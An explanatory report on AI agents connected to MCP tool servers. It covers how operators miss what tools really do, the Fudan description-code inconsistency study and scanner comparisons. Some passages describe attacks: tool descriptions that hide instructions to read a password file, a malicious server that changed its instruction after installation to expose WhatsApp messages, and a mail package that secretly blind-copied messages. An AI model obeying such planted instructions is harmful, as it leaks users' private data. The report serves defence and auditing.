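# Deploying AI agents without knowing all that their tools let them do

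## What does it mean not to know what an agent can do?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, picks an action, gets the result and picks again until the task is done. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call. The model receives each tool as a name, a description and a list of inputs. Some tools read files or query a database, while others send mail, move money or run code. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, connects its tools and is responsible for its use.

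A language model without tools produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. With tools, the model can act without that decision, so what an agent can do depends largely on what its tools can do. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study of about 177,000 tools, Stein (2026) calls the actions available to an agent its action space and argues that the agent's tools define this space. Operators often cannot describe it, even for agents they have run for months.

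### How an agent reaches its tools

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools in the standard's format. It may run on the user's machine or remotely on a vendor's computers. The host is the application, such as a desktop chat program or code editor, that runs the model, connects to the servers and shows approval requests to people. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent and combines what the servers return. By design, the servers cannot read the whole conversation or see into one another.

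David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began building MCP at Anthropic in the summer of 2024, and the company released it as open source that November. In December 2025, when Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers, it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it had founded with Block and OpenAI (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The foundation had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in the same month a year before. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since an automated build that fetches the same package every night adds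 to the count each time.

### A support agent with 19 tools

An imaginary firm of thirty people sells and repairs boilers. It runs an agent that helps its support staff answer customers, and the agent has 19 tools from three MCP servers.

| Server | Tools | Of these | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket server | 6 | 3 read text that outsiders wrote | assign a ticket, close it, add an internal note |
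| File server | 8 | 5 read private files | create, move and delete files |
| Mail server | 5 | 2 send messages outside the firm | save a draft, label a message, write to a colleague |

Suppose a support clerk asks the agent what the customer on ticket 812 is complaining about. By then the host has requested a list of tools from each server. To get the list, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool with its name, description and input schema. Some entries also include annotations, which are optional hints about how the tool behaves. The host gives the model these entries along with the clerk's question. The model selects the tool that reads a ticket and fills in the number 812.

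The host may now prompt the clerk to approve the call. If she approves, or if the host doesn't prompt her, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its code, which logs in to the ticket system, fetches the complaint, and returns the text. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model then answers the clerk or selects another tool, which repeats the process.

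The approval step is optional in practice. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It also leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the host.

An operator who kept a full copy of this exchange would have the tool's entry, the arguments and the result, but no record of what the server did between the call and the result. The server could return exactly the same text whether it only read the ticket or also sent a copy to a stranger.

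### Declared capabilities and the capability surface

An agent's declared capabilities are what a reader can learn about its tools from the names, descriptions and input lists that the servers provide. For the support agent, there are 19 entries, which the firm's owner could read in a few minutes. The agent's capability surface is everything it can cause through its tools, credentials and data, alone or in combination, and nobody gives the owner a list of that.

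An agent's declared capabilities can overstate or understate what it can do. If the file server's login permits only reading, the delete tool fails whenever the agent calls it, so the declared capabilities overstate what the agent can do. This kind of error does little harm, but the serious errors are omissions, where the agent can cause something that no entry describes.

As Stein points out, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive if the user enables a tool made for it. It can also get there with a browser tool and the user's login, or with a tool that runs code and the right access tokens. Only the first tool's entry has to mention Google Drive. Browsers and command lines are general-purpose tools whose possible effects nobody can list one by one, so no set of entries will describe everything an agent with either one can do.

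The surface describes only what is possible. How likely the agent is to do any of it depends on the model, its instructions and the people who write to it. A careful model with a very wide surface may go for years without an accident, but its operator is then relying on the model's conduct and should at least know that.

In MCP, the word "capabilities" has a narrower meaning, which can cause confusion. It refers to the features that a client and a server support, such as the server's ability to offer tools or to send a notice when its list of tools changes. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a revision in July that removed the opening handshake. Clients now send their capabilities with every request, and servers list theirs in response to a discovery call, which clients may skip. Even when all this information is accurate, the operator learns nothing from it about what the tools do to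 files and mailboxes.

### Six things an operator may not know

An operator may not know which servers an agent connects to, which tools those servers offer, what each tool really does, what its credentials give access to, what the tools can do together, or what has changed since somebody approved them. The boiler firm has an example of each of these gaps.

The owner connected the ticket server and the file server himself. A clerk later added the mail server because she was tired of copying replies by hand, and she told nobody. The mail server is unregistered, meaning that it is in use but missing from the firm's inventory (the trade press calls this a "shadow" server). The owner therefore believes that his agent has 14 tools and cannot send messages outside the firm. He will not check the other five tools because he does not know the agent has them.

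The owner knows about the file server, which he connected so that the agent could read repair manuals. He has forgotten, or never noticed, that it came with eight tools and that one of them deletes files. Checking the tool list again may not show him what the agent can do, because the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to return different tools to callers with different permissions. The list he sees under his own login may differ from the agent's.

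The deployer may also not know what a tool does when the agent calls it. The server's developer writes the tool's description as free text, and nothing in the protocol compares it with the code. On the ticket server, the tool that closes a ticket has the description "Marks a ticket as resolved", but its code also cancels any engineer's visit still due under that ticket. This is an undeclared side effect, which is something a tool does that its description does not mention. It need not involve deceit, since the developer may have added the cancellation later, for a good reason, and not updated the description. Researchers call the mismatch a description-code inconsistency. Annotations do not help much, because the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and somebody still has to decide which servers to trust.

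What an agent can do depends on its credentials as well as its tools. A credential is a key, token or login, and its scope is the set of systems and operations it opens. The owner was in a hurry and gave the file server a token from his own account, so the five reading tools can reach payroll and the supplier contracts as well as the manuals. The server uses that token for every request, so a trainee who cannot open the payroll folder can ask the agent what is in it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and a post from the Agentic AI Foundation applies the term to tool servers that act with their own credentials for many callers. The post recommends a token that reaches only what the server's tools need. Operators do not always have a convenient way to limit access like this. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security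 Agency, describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, gave it blanket access to act for them, which let its tools read and write across both private and public repositories.

Suppose a customer innocently writes in a ticket to ask for the price list the firm quotes from. The agent reads the ticket, searches the files and finds the internal list, which shows the firm's costs and every customer's discount. It pastes the list into a reply and sends it. Every tool worked as described. The leak came from a tool chain, a sequence of calls in which the output of one feeds the next. The developer of the file server could not have warned against it, having no way of knowing that a mail server would be present. A blog post from March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) attributes the risk to the session, meaning the mix of tools a user has running at one time, rather than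 to any single server.

When the owner approved the file server in March, its delete tool moved files to a bin from which staff could restore them. In June the vendor changed the code, and deletion became permanent, but the tool's name, description and inputs stayed the same. MCP provides for a notice when the list of tools changes, but new code for a tool already on the list does not trigger it. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval. Users often do not learn of the change, whether it is malicious or well meant.

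Closing one of these gaps leaves the others open. A perfect inventory of servers would not have revealed the cancelled visits. Reading the code of all 19 tools would have revealed them, but the owner still would not have known how much his token gave access to. A tool that a developer builds directly into the host, without MCP, raises most of the same questions, but MCP makes it easy for anyone to combine tools from different sources.

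### Why it matters when nobody attacks

Agents' tools can cause harm without an attacker, though much of the writing on them concerns attackers, and with reason. At the boiler firm, the clerk wanted to save time, the vendor tidied up its code and the customer asked a fair question. Real losses have also occurred without an attacker. Stein cites mistakes by agents in production that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and traces them to tools that allowed irreversible actions.

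Approval means less when the person giving it does not know what the agent can do. When the owner approved the file server, he had in mind a program that reads manuals. His consent covers deletion and payroll only in the sense that he did not exclude them. The clerk has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the host asks whether to close ticket 812 and she clicks "allow", she has agreed to close a ticket, but she does not know that closing it means the engineer will not come on Thursday. More frequent prompts would not help her, because that fact is not in the prompt.

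Oversight during the work depends on the same knowledge. The Japanese trade-press article *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所* (@IT) recounts a hypothetical case that Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation presented at a conference in Tokyo in September 2026. A support agent owes a customer $48 for an order that never arrived, but it refunds $4,800. The order record correctly listed 4,800 cents, but the model dropped the unit when it called the refund tool, and the tool read the number as dollars. Jones asked the audience whether the team, the runtime, the model, or the tool and its data was at fault, and the team got the most votes. Jones answered that the model had made the mistake and that the team had to bear the result.

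A reviewer who checked that call against the order would have seen 4800 in both places. Unless the amount struck her as odd, she could have stopped the refund only if she knew that the tool counts in dollars. Review after the event is also limited because, according to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, which makes it harder to respond to an incident and establish who was accountable.

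Firms operate without knowing everything their employees can do. Employees have keys to more doors than their jobs require, for example. This is a good reason not to demand complete knowledge of every tool, especially one that only fetches the weather. But a firm can ask an employee what she has access to, and she does not gain new abilities overnight because a vendor changed some code, whereas a change to a remote server can immediately alter what every agent that calls it is able to do.

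The question of who approved an agent's tools comes up again when deciding who is liable for damage the agent caused. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that its members are asking who is accountable when an agent acts on their behalf. The law will differ from country to country, but any answer has to start with who allowed what. If the internal price list reaches a customer, the boiler firm will find that the owner allowed two servers and a clerk allowed a third, but that no one considered what the three could do together.

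## What does an operator see when connecting a tool server?

The boiler firm's owner decided to trust the ticket server after looking at what his screen showed when he connected it. Nearly all of that text came from the server, so its developer wrote it.

### Connecting a server, step by step

The owner first tells the host where to find the server. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied four desktop hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) in which a user does this with a few lines in a configuration file. The lines give a command that starts a program on the user's machine if the server is local, or a web address if it is remote. Some servers also need a key or token in the file, so the owner may hand over a credential before the host has shown him any tools.

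The next step used to be the opening handshake, which settled the protocol version and opened a session, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The revision of 28 July 2026, still the newest, removed both the handshake and the session, and each request now carries the protocol version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Older servers still expect the handshake, so a host must support both ways of connecting to work with old and new servers.

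A client can begin by sending a server a `server/discover` request, which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to support. The reply lists the protocol versions and features the server supports, and usually the server's name and version number. It may also include instructions for the model on how to use the server. The protocol does not verify the name, so developers can choose any name they like, and hosts should not base security decisions on it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. Trust depends instead on the server's web address or its location on disk.

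The client then sends the `tools/list` request and receives the entries, sometimes over several pages. The reply also states how long the host may treat the list as fresh, which is 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) in the Model Context Protocol specification's example. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so the ticket server and the file server could each offer a tool named `search`. The specification recommends that hosts distinguish such tools, for instance by adding a server identifier before each name. The identifier should not be the name that the server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same one. Ambiguous names are a real risk. The NSA describes systems that looked up tools by name and could be tricked into loading an attacker's code.

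Hosts differ in how much of this they show the owner. Li and Gao found two styles of display. The simple one shows the server's name, whether it is connected and a switch to turn it off. The complete one lists every tool with its description and inputs, and gives each tool its own switch. With the simple display, the owner sees one line for the ticket server, while the model receives six entries. The specification recommends, but does not require, that hosts make clear which tools the model can use.

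### What a tool entry contains and leaves out

The entry for the tool that closes tickets might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "close_ticket",
  "title": "Close ticket",
  "description": "Marks a ticket as resolved",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Number of the ticket"
      }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
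  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool in calls, and the optional `title` is a label for people to read. The `description` is free text. The `inputSchema` specifies the format of the inputs, here one piece of text that the model must supply. A developer can also add an icon and an output schema, which specifies the format of the result.

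The entry does not include the tool's code, so the owner cannot see that closing a ticket also cancels the engineer's visit. It also has no fields for the account the server logs in with, what that account can reach, or where the data goes next. The ticket server might pass every complaint to a translation service or keep a copy for a year, and the entry would look the same.

A detailed schema doesn't fill these gaps, because it limits the form of a call but not its effects. One of the specification's own examples, `execute_sql`, runs commands on a database. It takes a region and a query, which the schema describes as "The SQL query to execute". That description is accurate, but the query could fetch one customer's address or, if the login allows it, delete the whole customer table.

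The schema may not cover everything the server requests. Under the July revision, a server can respond to a call by requesting more information from the user, such as a GitHub username, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. The owner could not have learned about this request from the tool list.

Developers can put extra information in a general-purpose field, `_meta`. A firm that builds both its servers and its host could use it to record which credential each tool relies on. This would not help the boiler firm, since an off-the-shelf host ignores entries it was not built to read.

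### Annotations and why hosts should not trust them

The sample entry ends with the annotations, which MCP introduced in its March 2025 revision. They consist of a display title and four yes-or-no hints. The server's developer writes them and may leave any of them out.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something and not just add to it | True |
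| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with things outside a closed system | True |

A host that follows the defaults assumes that a tool with no annotations may delete data and contact outsiders. But many servers come without annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

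Hosts use the hints mainly to decide when to ask for approval. A host might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. A false hint can therefore do more harm than a missing one. If a server labels its delete tool as read-only, a host that relies on the label may skip the prompt that would have protected the user's files.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, raised this problem during the protocol's original review, when he asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by defining annotations as hints that count as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and by letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

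This leaves open what makes a server trusted. Most hosts treat every installed server as trusted. This reasoning is nearly circular, since the owner may install a server partly because its tools carry reassuring labels, and the host then accepts those labels because the server is installed. Annotations make more sense for a company that runs its own servers, because it knows who wrote the annotations and can correct them.

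Even there, a label written in good faith can go out of date. The sample entry marks `close_ticket` as not destructive, which was true when the tool only changed a ticket's status. It stopped being true when the developer made the tool cancel visits too.

### What approval prompts show

The owner and his staff may see two kinds of approval request. In the NSA's example of the GitHub server, the user first agrees to let the server access an account, then approves individual actions by clicking "yes" or "allow". The first request usually comes once, when the user connects the server, and covers everything the credential gives access to. The second comes after the model has chosen a tool and before the client sends the call.

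All four hosts in Li and Gao's study asked for confirmation of every call by default. Hosts of this kind display the tool's name, its inputs and later its result, although some hide these details until the user expands them. The specification recommends showing the inputs before the call so that the user can notice if private data is about to be sent. When the agent tries to close a ticket, the clerk would see `close_ticket` and the number 812, and could catch a wrong ticket number but not the cancelled visit.

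The annotations could at least have given her a warning, but in March 2026 no MCP host displayed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest widely used feature was a read-only mode for GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

Many tool calls run without a confirmation prompt. The hosts that Li and Gao studied offer an auto-run mode, which can cover every tool on every connected server or only the tools and servers that the user has picked. Model Context Protocol (2025), the overview of the November 2025 revision, states that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. But the NSA notes that, according to the protocol's own documentation, MCP cannot enforce such principles. An operator has to check the settings on each copy of the host, because a clerk could have switched on auto-run months ago.

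There are good reasons to use auto-run. Shen and colleagues include consent fatigue, which comes from clicking through many identical prompts, among their 38 threats. The March post describes developers of autonomous agents who treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, running the agent in a closed environment with limited access. This is reasonable if the sandbox is tight. But in an ordinary office with live mail and customer files, removing the prompt may remove the only chance for a person to see the inputs before the call goes out.

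Some agents run at night or on a schedule, when no user is there to approve their actions. A draft MCP extension for file transfers, described by the project in November 2026, has the host get the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent. The operator's approval then consists of rules somebody wrote beforehand, and those rules are limited by what that person knew about the tools.

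### The model may read more than the person does

Even an attentive clerk may not see the text that the model reads. The host can show her the title "Close ticket" while giving the model the full description, the notes attached to each input and any general instructions from the server. The specification lets the host choose the form of the display, so the two versions need not match. In the simple display that Li and Gao describe, the user sees none of the text that the model receives about the tools.

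The model chooses tools based on their descriptions, which can contain instructions as well as facts. A weather tool's description could include an instruction to read a file of passwords first and put its contents in the request. Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not validate descriptions and that they are not visible to most monitoring systems. Notes inside the input schema can also contain instructions, which anyone who checks only the main description would miss.

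Li and Gao found that hosts pass this material to the model and carry out the model's call without independently checking it. To know what the model was told, an operator therefore needs the full reply to `tools/list`, including the notes on each input. The request must use the agent's credentials, since a server may return a different list to another caller.

### What can change after approval

The owner's approval covers the server as it was when he connected it. A remote server's vendor can replace the code at any time, as the file server's vendor did when it made deletion permanent. A local server can also change if the command in the configuration file fetches the newest version of the package each time the host starts the server.

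The wording of the list can also change. The hosts in Li and Gao's study fetched fresh entries when the user restarted the host, edited its configuration or switched a server off and on again. The model then works from the new descriptions, whether or not the owner has read them. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp, the messaging service. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation, so reading every description that day would have revealed nothing wrong. After its second use, the server switched to a harmful instruction, and the client exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

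MCP's notice of a changed tool list gives limited protection. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server may send the notice only to clients that have asked for it, and a server that does not support such notices can leave them out when it confirms the subscription. The notice indicates that the list has changed but does not identify the tool or the change. To find out, the host has to fetch the list again and compare it with an old copy, if it kept one. The protocol does not require the host to show the owner the difference.

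The NSA warned in May 2026 that trusted servers can often change without fresh approval, and this applies even where the host has an approval process. A server can receive continual small improvements in the background, and a service that was harmless at first may later reach sensitive resources without triggering a review. The guidance draws on documentation and published cases rather than a survey, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. But the protocol does allow such unapproved changes, and the WhatsApp demonstration shows one way to exploit them.

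An operator may also never see a full list of tools. A model can take in only so much text at once, and hundreds of tool entries use up much of it, so some hosts hold most entries back and let the model search for a tool when it needs one. A server can do something similar with two tools, one that searches a catalogue of operations and one that runs the operation the model picks. The operator would then see two entries for an agent that can perform several hundred operations. Operators have good reason to want this design, because it makes the agent cheaper to run and can help the model choose well, but they have to ask for the catalogue separately.

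The July revision rules out one version of this practice. A server's tool list may still change over time, but no longer as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. So a server cannot add tools to the list because the model has called another tool that unlocks them, but it can still keep a catalogue behind a search tool. The NSA advises caution with dynamic tool discovery in general unless the operator can combine it with checks on where the tools come from or who may use them.

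Removing a tool from a list may not stop an agent from using it either. Li and Gao found in tests that when a conversation still mentioned a tool that no longer existed, the model could choose that tool and the host would try to call it. An owner who removes a tool should therefore also revoke the credential it used.

### The postmark-mcp update

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated mail such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that an update to postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send mail through the service, had begun copying users' messages to an outside address. According to Koi, earlier versions had worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the address in the blind-copy field of every message. Postmark said it had not made the package, despite its name.

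Suppose the boiler firm had used this package as its mail server. The clerk asks the agent to tell a customer when the engineer is coming, and the host shows her the recipient, subject and text. All three are correct, so she approves. The server's own code then adds the extra recipient, and the customer receives exactly the message the clerk approved.

This can happen without any change to the tool's entry, so the server has no new list to announce. Accurate annotations would not have helped, because a tool that sends mail already counts as one that deals with the outside world. Somebody could have found the extra line by comparing the new code with the old, or noticed the unknown address in the mail service's records, but neither check is part of connecting an MCP server.

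The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have since worked on related problems. By March 2026 they had five open proposals for new annotations or similar features, including one on trust and sensitivity that came out of gaps GitHub and OpenAI had found when running MCP in production. They were also forming an interest group on annotations, with participants including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. That spring, the MCP group's charter listed four active proposals, all still drafts, including one for checks before a tool runs.

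The July revision stopped tool lists from varying between connections, required servers to state how long a list stays fresh, and moved change notices to a stream that clients opt into. These changes make it easier for a host to track its tools. However, none of the changes listed for the revision requires a host to ask for approval again when a tool changes, and none would reveal new code behind an unchanged entry. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027.

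The maintainers advise using annotations for information and relying on firmer controls for safety guarantees. If a tool must not send data to strangers, they recommend network controls or a sandbox. These are hard to apply to a mail tool, because the tool has to reach the mail service and the blind copy goes through that same service. An operator can instead pin the approved version, so that the host runs no other code until somebody has reviewed the update. Pinning works for a package on the firm's own machine, but the vendor of a remote server can still change its code, and the firm has no copy to compare.

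## How often do tool descriptions misstate what the code does?

A programmer who compared the code of `close_ticket` with its description would see that the description doesn't mention cancelling the engineer's visit, but few operators have the time or skill to check every tool this way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai compared the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code and judged 1,907 of them, or about one in nine, inconsistent. Their paper, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (June 2026), is one of the most detailed counts of such mismatches.

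### What counts as an inconsistency

The Fudan group treats a tool as a pair, $T = (D, C)$. $D$ is everything the model sees that explains the tool, meaning its name, input schema and free-text description. $C$ is the code. Each side has a function, written $\Phi$, which is what the tool does for the caller, and a set of effects, written $\Psi$, which is what a call does to the surroundings. The definition of description-code inconsistency (DCI) is then:

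$$\mathrm{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

A tool is inconsistent, whatever the developer intended, if its actual function differs from the claimed one or if it has any effect that the description does not disclose. The test is stricter for functions than for effects. A tool that does less than its description claims fails, but one whose description mentions a deletion it never carries out can still pass.

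The group divides inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrates them with a tool that searches files.

| Subtype | The description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
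| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Also opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to an outside server |

The top four rows concern function and the bottom three are undeclared side effects, but some faults could fit either category. One reader might call the cancelled visit an undeclared function of `close_ticket`, while another might call it a state mutation. A tool can have both kinds of fault, but the group's totals count it once, under its main subtype.

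### How the checker reads a tool

To cover so many tools, the group wrote a program called DCIChecker, which collects each tool's code and has a language model judge it. The program first finds where a server registers its tools, which Python developers do in four common ways. In one of these, the developer writes no separate description, so MCP's Python kit uses the docstring, a comment at the top of the function.

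A tool call may start a function that is only a few lines long and calls other functions to do the real work. For example, `close_ticket` might call a helper that updates the status, which calls another that clears the calendar. DCIChecker follows such calls through the server's own code to a depth of three and bundles the functions it finds. It skips common libraries for jobs such as arithmetic and dates. It also separately lists calls that can access the network, files, stored secrets or other programs.

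Tracing calls to three levels seems to be enough for most tools. Of 9,975 tools whose calls the group traced, 63.3% needed only the entry function, and just 4.7% of the calls remaining at the depth limit led to more of the server's own code. But DCIChecker never runs a tool and cannot detect what happens on someone else's computers. If the ticket vendor's system cancelled the visit when it received the status "resolved", the bundle would contain no sign of it.

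The program then sends the description and the bundle to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two separate prompts. One tells the model that it specializes in finding consistent pairs, and the other that it specializes in finding inconsistent ones. The group uses both because models' answers tend to follow the framing of a question. If both answers give the same label, including the subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. If they differ, a third prompt tells the model to reread the code and description, weigh the two explanations and ignore trivial differences.

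The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. The group tested each version on 400 real tools that its members had labelled by hand, 197 of them as inconsistent. The prompt to look for consistency detected only 93 of the 197. The prompt to look for faults detected all 197 but also wrongly flagged 53 consistent tools. The full procedure detected 192, with eight false alarms, and needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

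The second test set had 560 tools, and the group had deliberately written inconsistencies into half of them. The consistency prompt did much better on this set, catching about 92% of the inconsistencies. Mismatches that developers produce by accident are evidently harder to detect. An operator who pastes a tool's code into a chatbot and asks whether the description is accurate is using something close to the weaker prompt, so a reassuring answer is only weak evidence that the description is accurate.

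### What the group found on 2,214 servers

The servers came from a collection that other researchers had gathered from several marketplaces. The group kept only those written in Python, the most widely used language for MCP servers.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools found | 19,200 | |
| Tools with a usable description | 17,030 | 88.7% of tools |
| Tools with no description | 2,170 | 11.3% of tools |
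| Tools judged inconsistent | 1,907 | 11.2% of described tools |
| Servers examined | 2,214 | |
| Servers with at least one inconsistent tool | 775 | 35.0% of servers |

The paper's headline rate of inconsistent tools is 9.93% (1,907 of 19,200). That total includes tools without a description, which have no text to compare with the code. Excluding them gives a more useful figure of 11.2%. Missing descriptions are also a problem, because they leave the model and the operator with only a name and a list of inputs. Some developers may not realise that the Python kit takes descriptions from docstrings.

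Servers with three or more inconsistent tools make up 8.27% of the sample but account for 60.3% of the cases, while 427 servers have exactly one. When a server has several, about two thirds of them share the same subtype of inconsistency, perhaps because one developer wrote them all from the same template. An operator who finds one undisclosed upload should therefore look for others on the same server first.

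For an agent with several servers, the rate per server may matter more than the rate per tool. If the boiler firm had drawn its three servers at random from this sample, the chance that at least one had an inconsistent tool would be about 73%. Nobody chooses servers at random, so this figure only illustrates how quickly the risk grows with the number of servers.

Mismatched functions account for 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects for the other 24.8%. The published examples vary in seriousness. One tool is described as providing local weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates. Another saves generated code to a file and also makes the file executable. A third, which should only echo a message, adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. Some of these look more like exercises than products, and the group's totals count an abandoned experiment the same as a server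 with thousands of users.

A mismatch matters more when the tool directly changes something outside the model, because an undisclosed effect is then more likely to be hard to undo. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's finding that such tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### How far to trust the estimate

The group reports that DCIChecker caught 97.46% of the inconsistent tools in the hand-labelled set. This recall figure is too high for the whole collection because the group built the set from 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. In the full collection, the checker passed about eight tools for every one it flagged, so an even split gives too little weight to the inconsistent tools it missed.

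The error counts from the hand check can be used to correct for this. Eight of the 200 flagged tools were consistent, and five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. The group did not publish the correction below, which is simple arithmetic on these counts.

| | Tools | Error rate in the sample | Inconsistent tools implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 8 of 200 wrongly flagged | about 1,830 |
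| Passed | 15,123 | 5 of 200 wrongly passed | about 380 |
| Total | 17,030 | | about 2,200 |

On this estimate, about 13% of described tools are inconsistent, and DCIChecker found about 83% of them. Because the estimate depends heavily on only five missed tools, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of misses runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. That puts the total number of inconsistent tools between 1,950 (94% recall) and 2,700 (68% recall). The published count is therefore probably too low, but not by a large factor.

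The interval accounts only for chance in which tools were sampled. Two of the paper's authors judged every tool in the sample, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. Other people might judge differently, especially when a description is merely vague. DCIChecker did worst on these descriptions, catching 26 of 40 ambiguous ones in the artificial set.

The same arithmetic shows why the group did not use the prompt that caught every real case. At least 45 of that prompt's 53 false alarms must have been among the 200 passed tools, since only eight of the flagged tools had descriptions that matched their code. At that rate, the prompt would raise roughly 3,400 false alarms over the whole collection, more than the likely number of real cases.

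### Do ordinary security scanners notice?

Many operators already run a security scanner and may assume that it would catch a misleading description. The Fudan group tested this with four general scanners. It also rebuilt MCPDiff, an earlier program that compares descriptions with code, because it could not find a public version that would run in its test. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) presented MCPDiff in *Don’t believe everything you read*. They applied it to 10,240 servers and found that about 13% had substantial mismatches.

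| Scanner | Purpose | Real cases caught, of 197 | Artificial cases caught, of 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Compares tool descriptions with code | 192 | 263 |
| MCPDiff, as rebuilt | Finds code that the documentation omits | 90 | 112 |
| Agent Scan | Finds risks in agents and MCP servers | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | Finds security faults in Python code | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | Finds risks in MCP servers | 21 | 8 |
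| Semgrep | Finds security faults in many languages | 5 | 12 |

Agent Scan, the best of the general scanners, missed 147 of the 197 confirmed cases. Even some of the cases it caught may not help much, because a general scanner may flag a risky line of code without reporting that the description is wrong. A clean result from these scanners is therefore little reason to believe a description, though their low scores do not make them bad scanners, since they look for other problems.

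DCIChecker's result of 192 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the test cases were ones it had flagged. The artificial set avoids this problem, but the group built it from the same seven subtypes that the checker looks for. The table also doesn't show how many false alarms the rival scanners raised.

MCPDiff found substantial mismatches in 13% of servers, which is close to the corrected 13% of tools only by coincidence. Li and colleagues compared each server's code with its README, the introductory page that developers write for people, and with similar files. They counted a mismatch as substantial when the match fell below 80%. A function missing from the README may still have an accurate tool entry, in which case the model receives a description of it and only people reading the README do not.

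The documentation of longport-mcp, a server for a brokerage service, omits the functions that submit and cancel orders. An agent's owner who chose the server after reading its README would not know that the agent could trade.

A server's popularity was a poor guide to the accuracy of its description. Descriptions fully matched the code for 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, but for 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. The worst mismatches were rarer among more popular servers, and none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars had one. Full matches may have become less common because popular servers do more, so there is more to leave out of a README.

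### Is overclaiming harmless?

One could argue that many of these mismatches don't matter, because if a tool does less than its description promises, the agent has less power than the operator thinks, and at worst a task fails. Li and colleagues take roughly this view and treat claims with no code behind them as "ignorable" under their threat model.

Overclaiming is the most common subtype in the Fudan count, at 35.4%, or about 675 tools. Undeclared side effects account for about 470 tools, and undeclared functions add to that number.

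A description can overclaim a safeguard as well as an ability. The Fudan group found a tool for submitting orders to the MAX exchange that, according to its description, requires the user to explicitly approve each order, but the code submits orders without that approval. Another tool is described as running queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but it executes any command it receives and saves the changes. A third is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues class all three as overclaiming because the code lacks something the description includes. In each case, the agent can do more harm than the description suggests. The group also notes a side effect for each of these tools, but its totals use only the main subtype, so the 470 may leave out similar cases.

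A description that claims a safeguard the code lacks is especially dangerous because it can lead an operator to turn off a real one. If the boiler firm's owner reads that a tool asks for approval before it sends money, he may turn off the host's own prompt, the only check that works, to spare his staff a second click.

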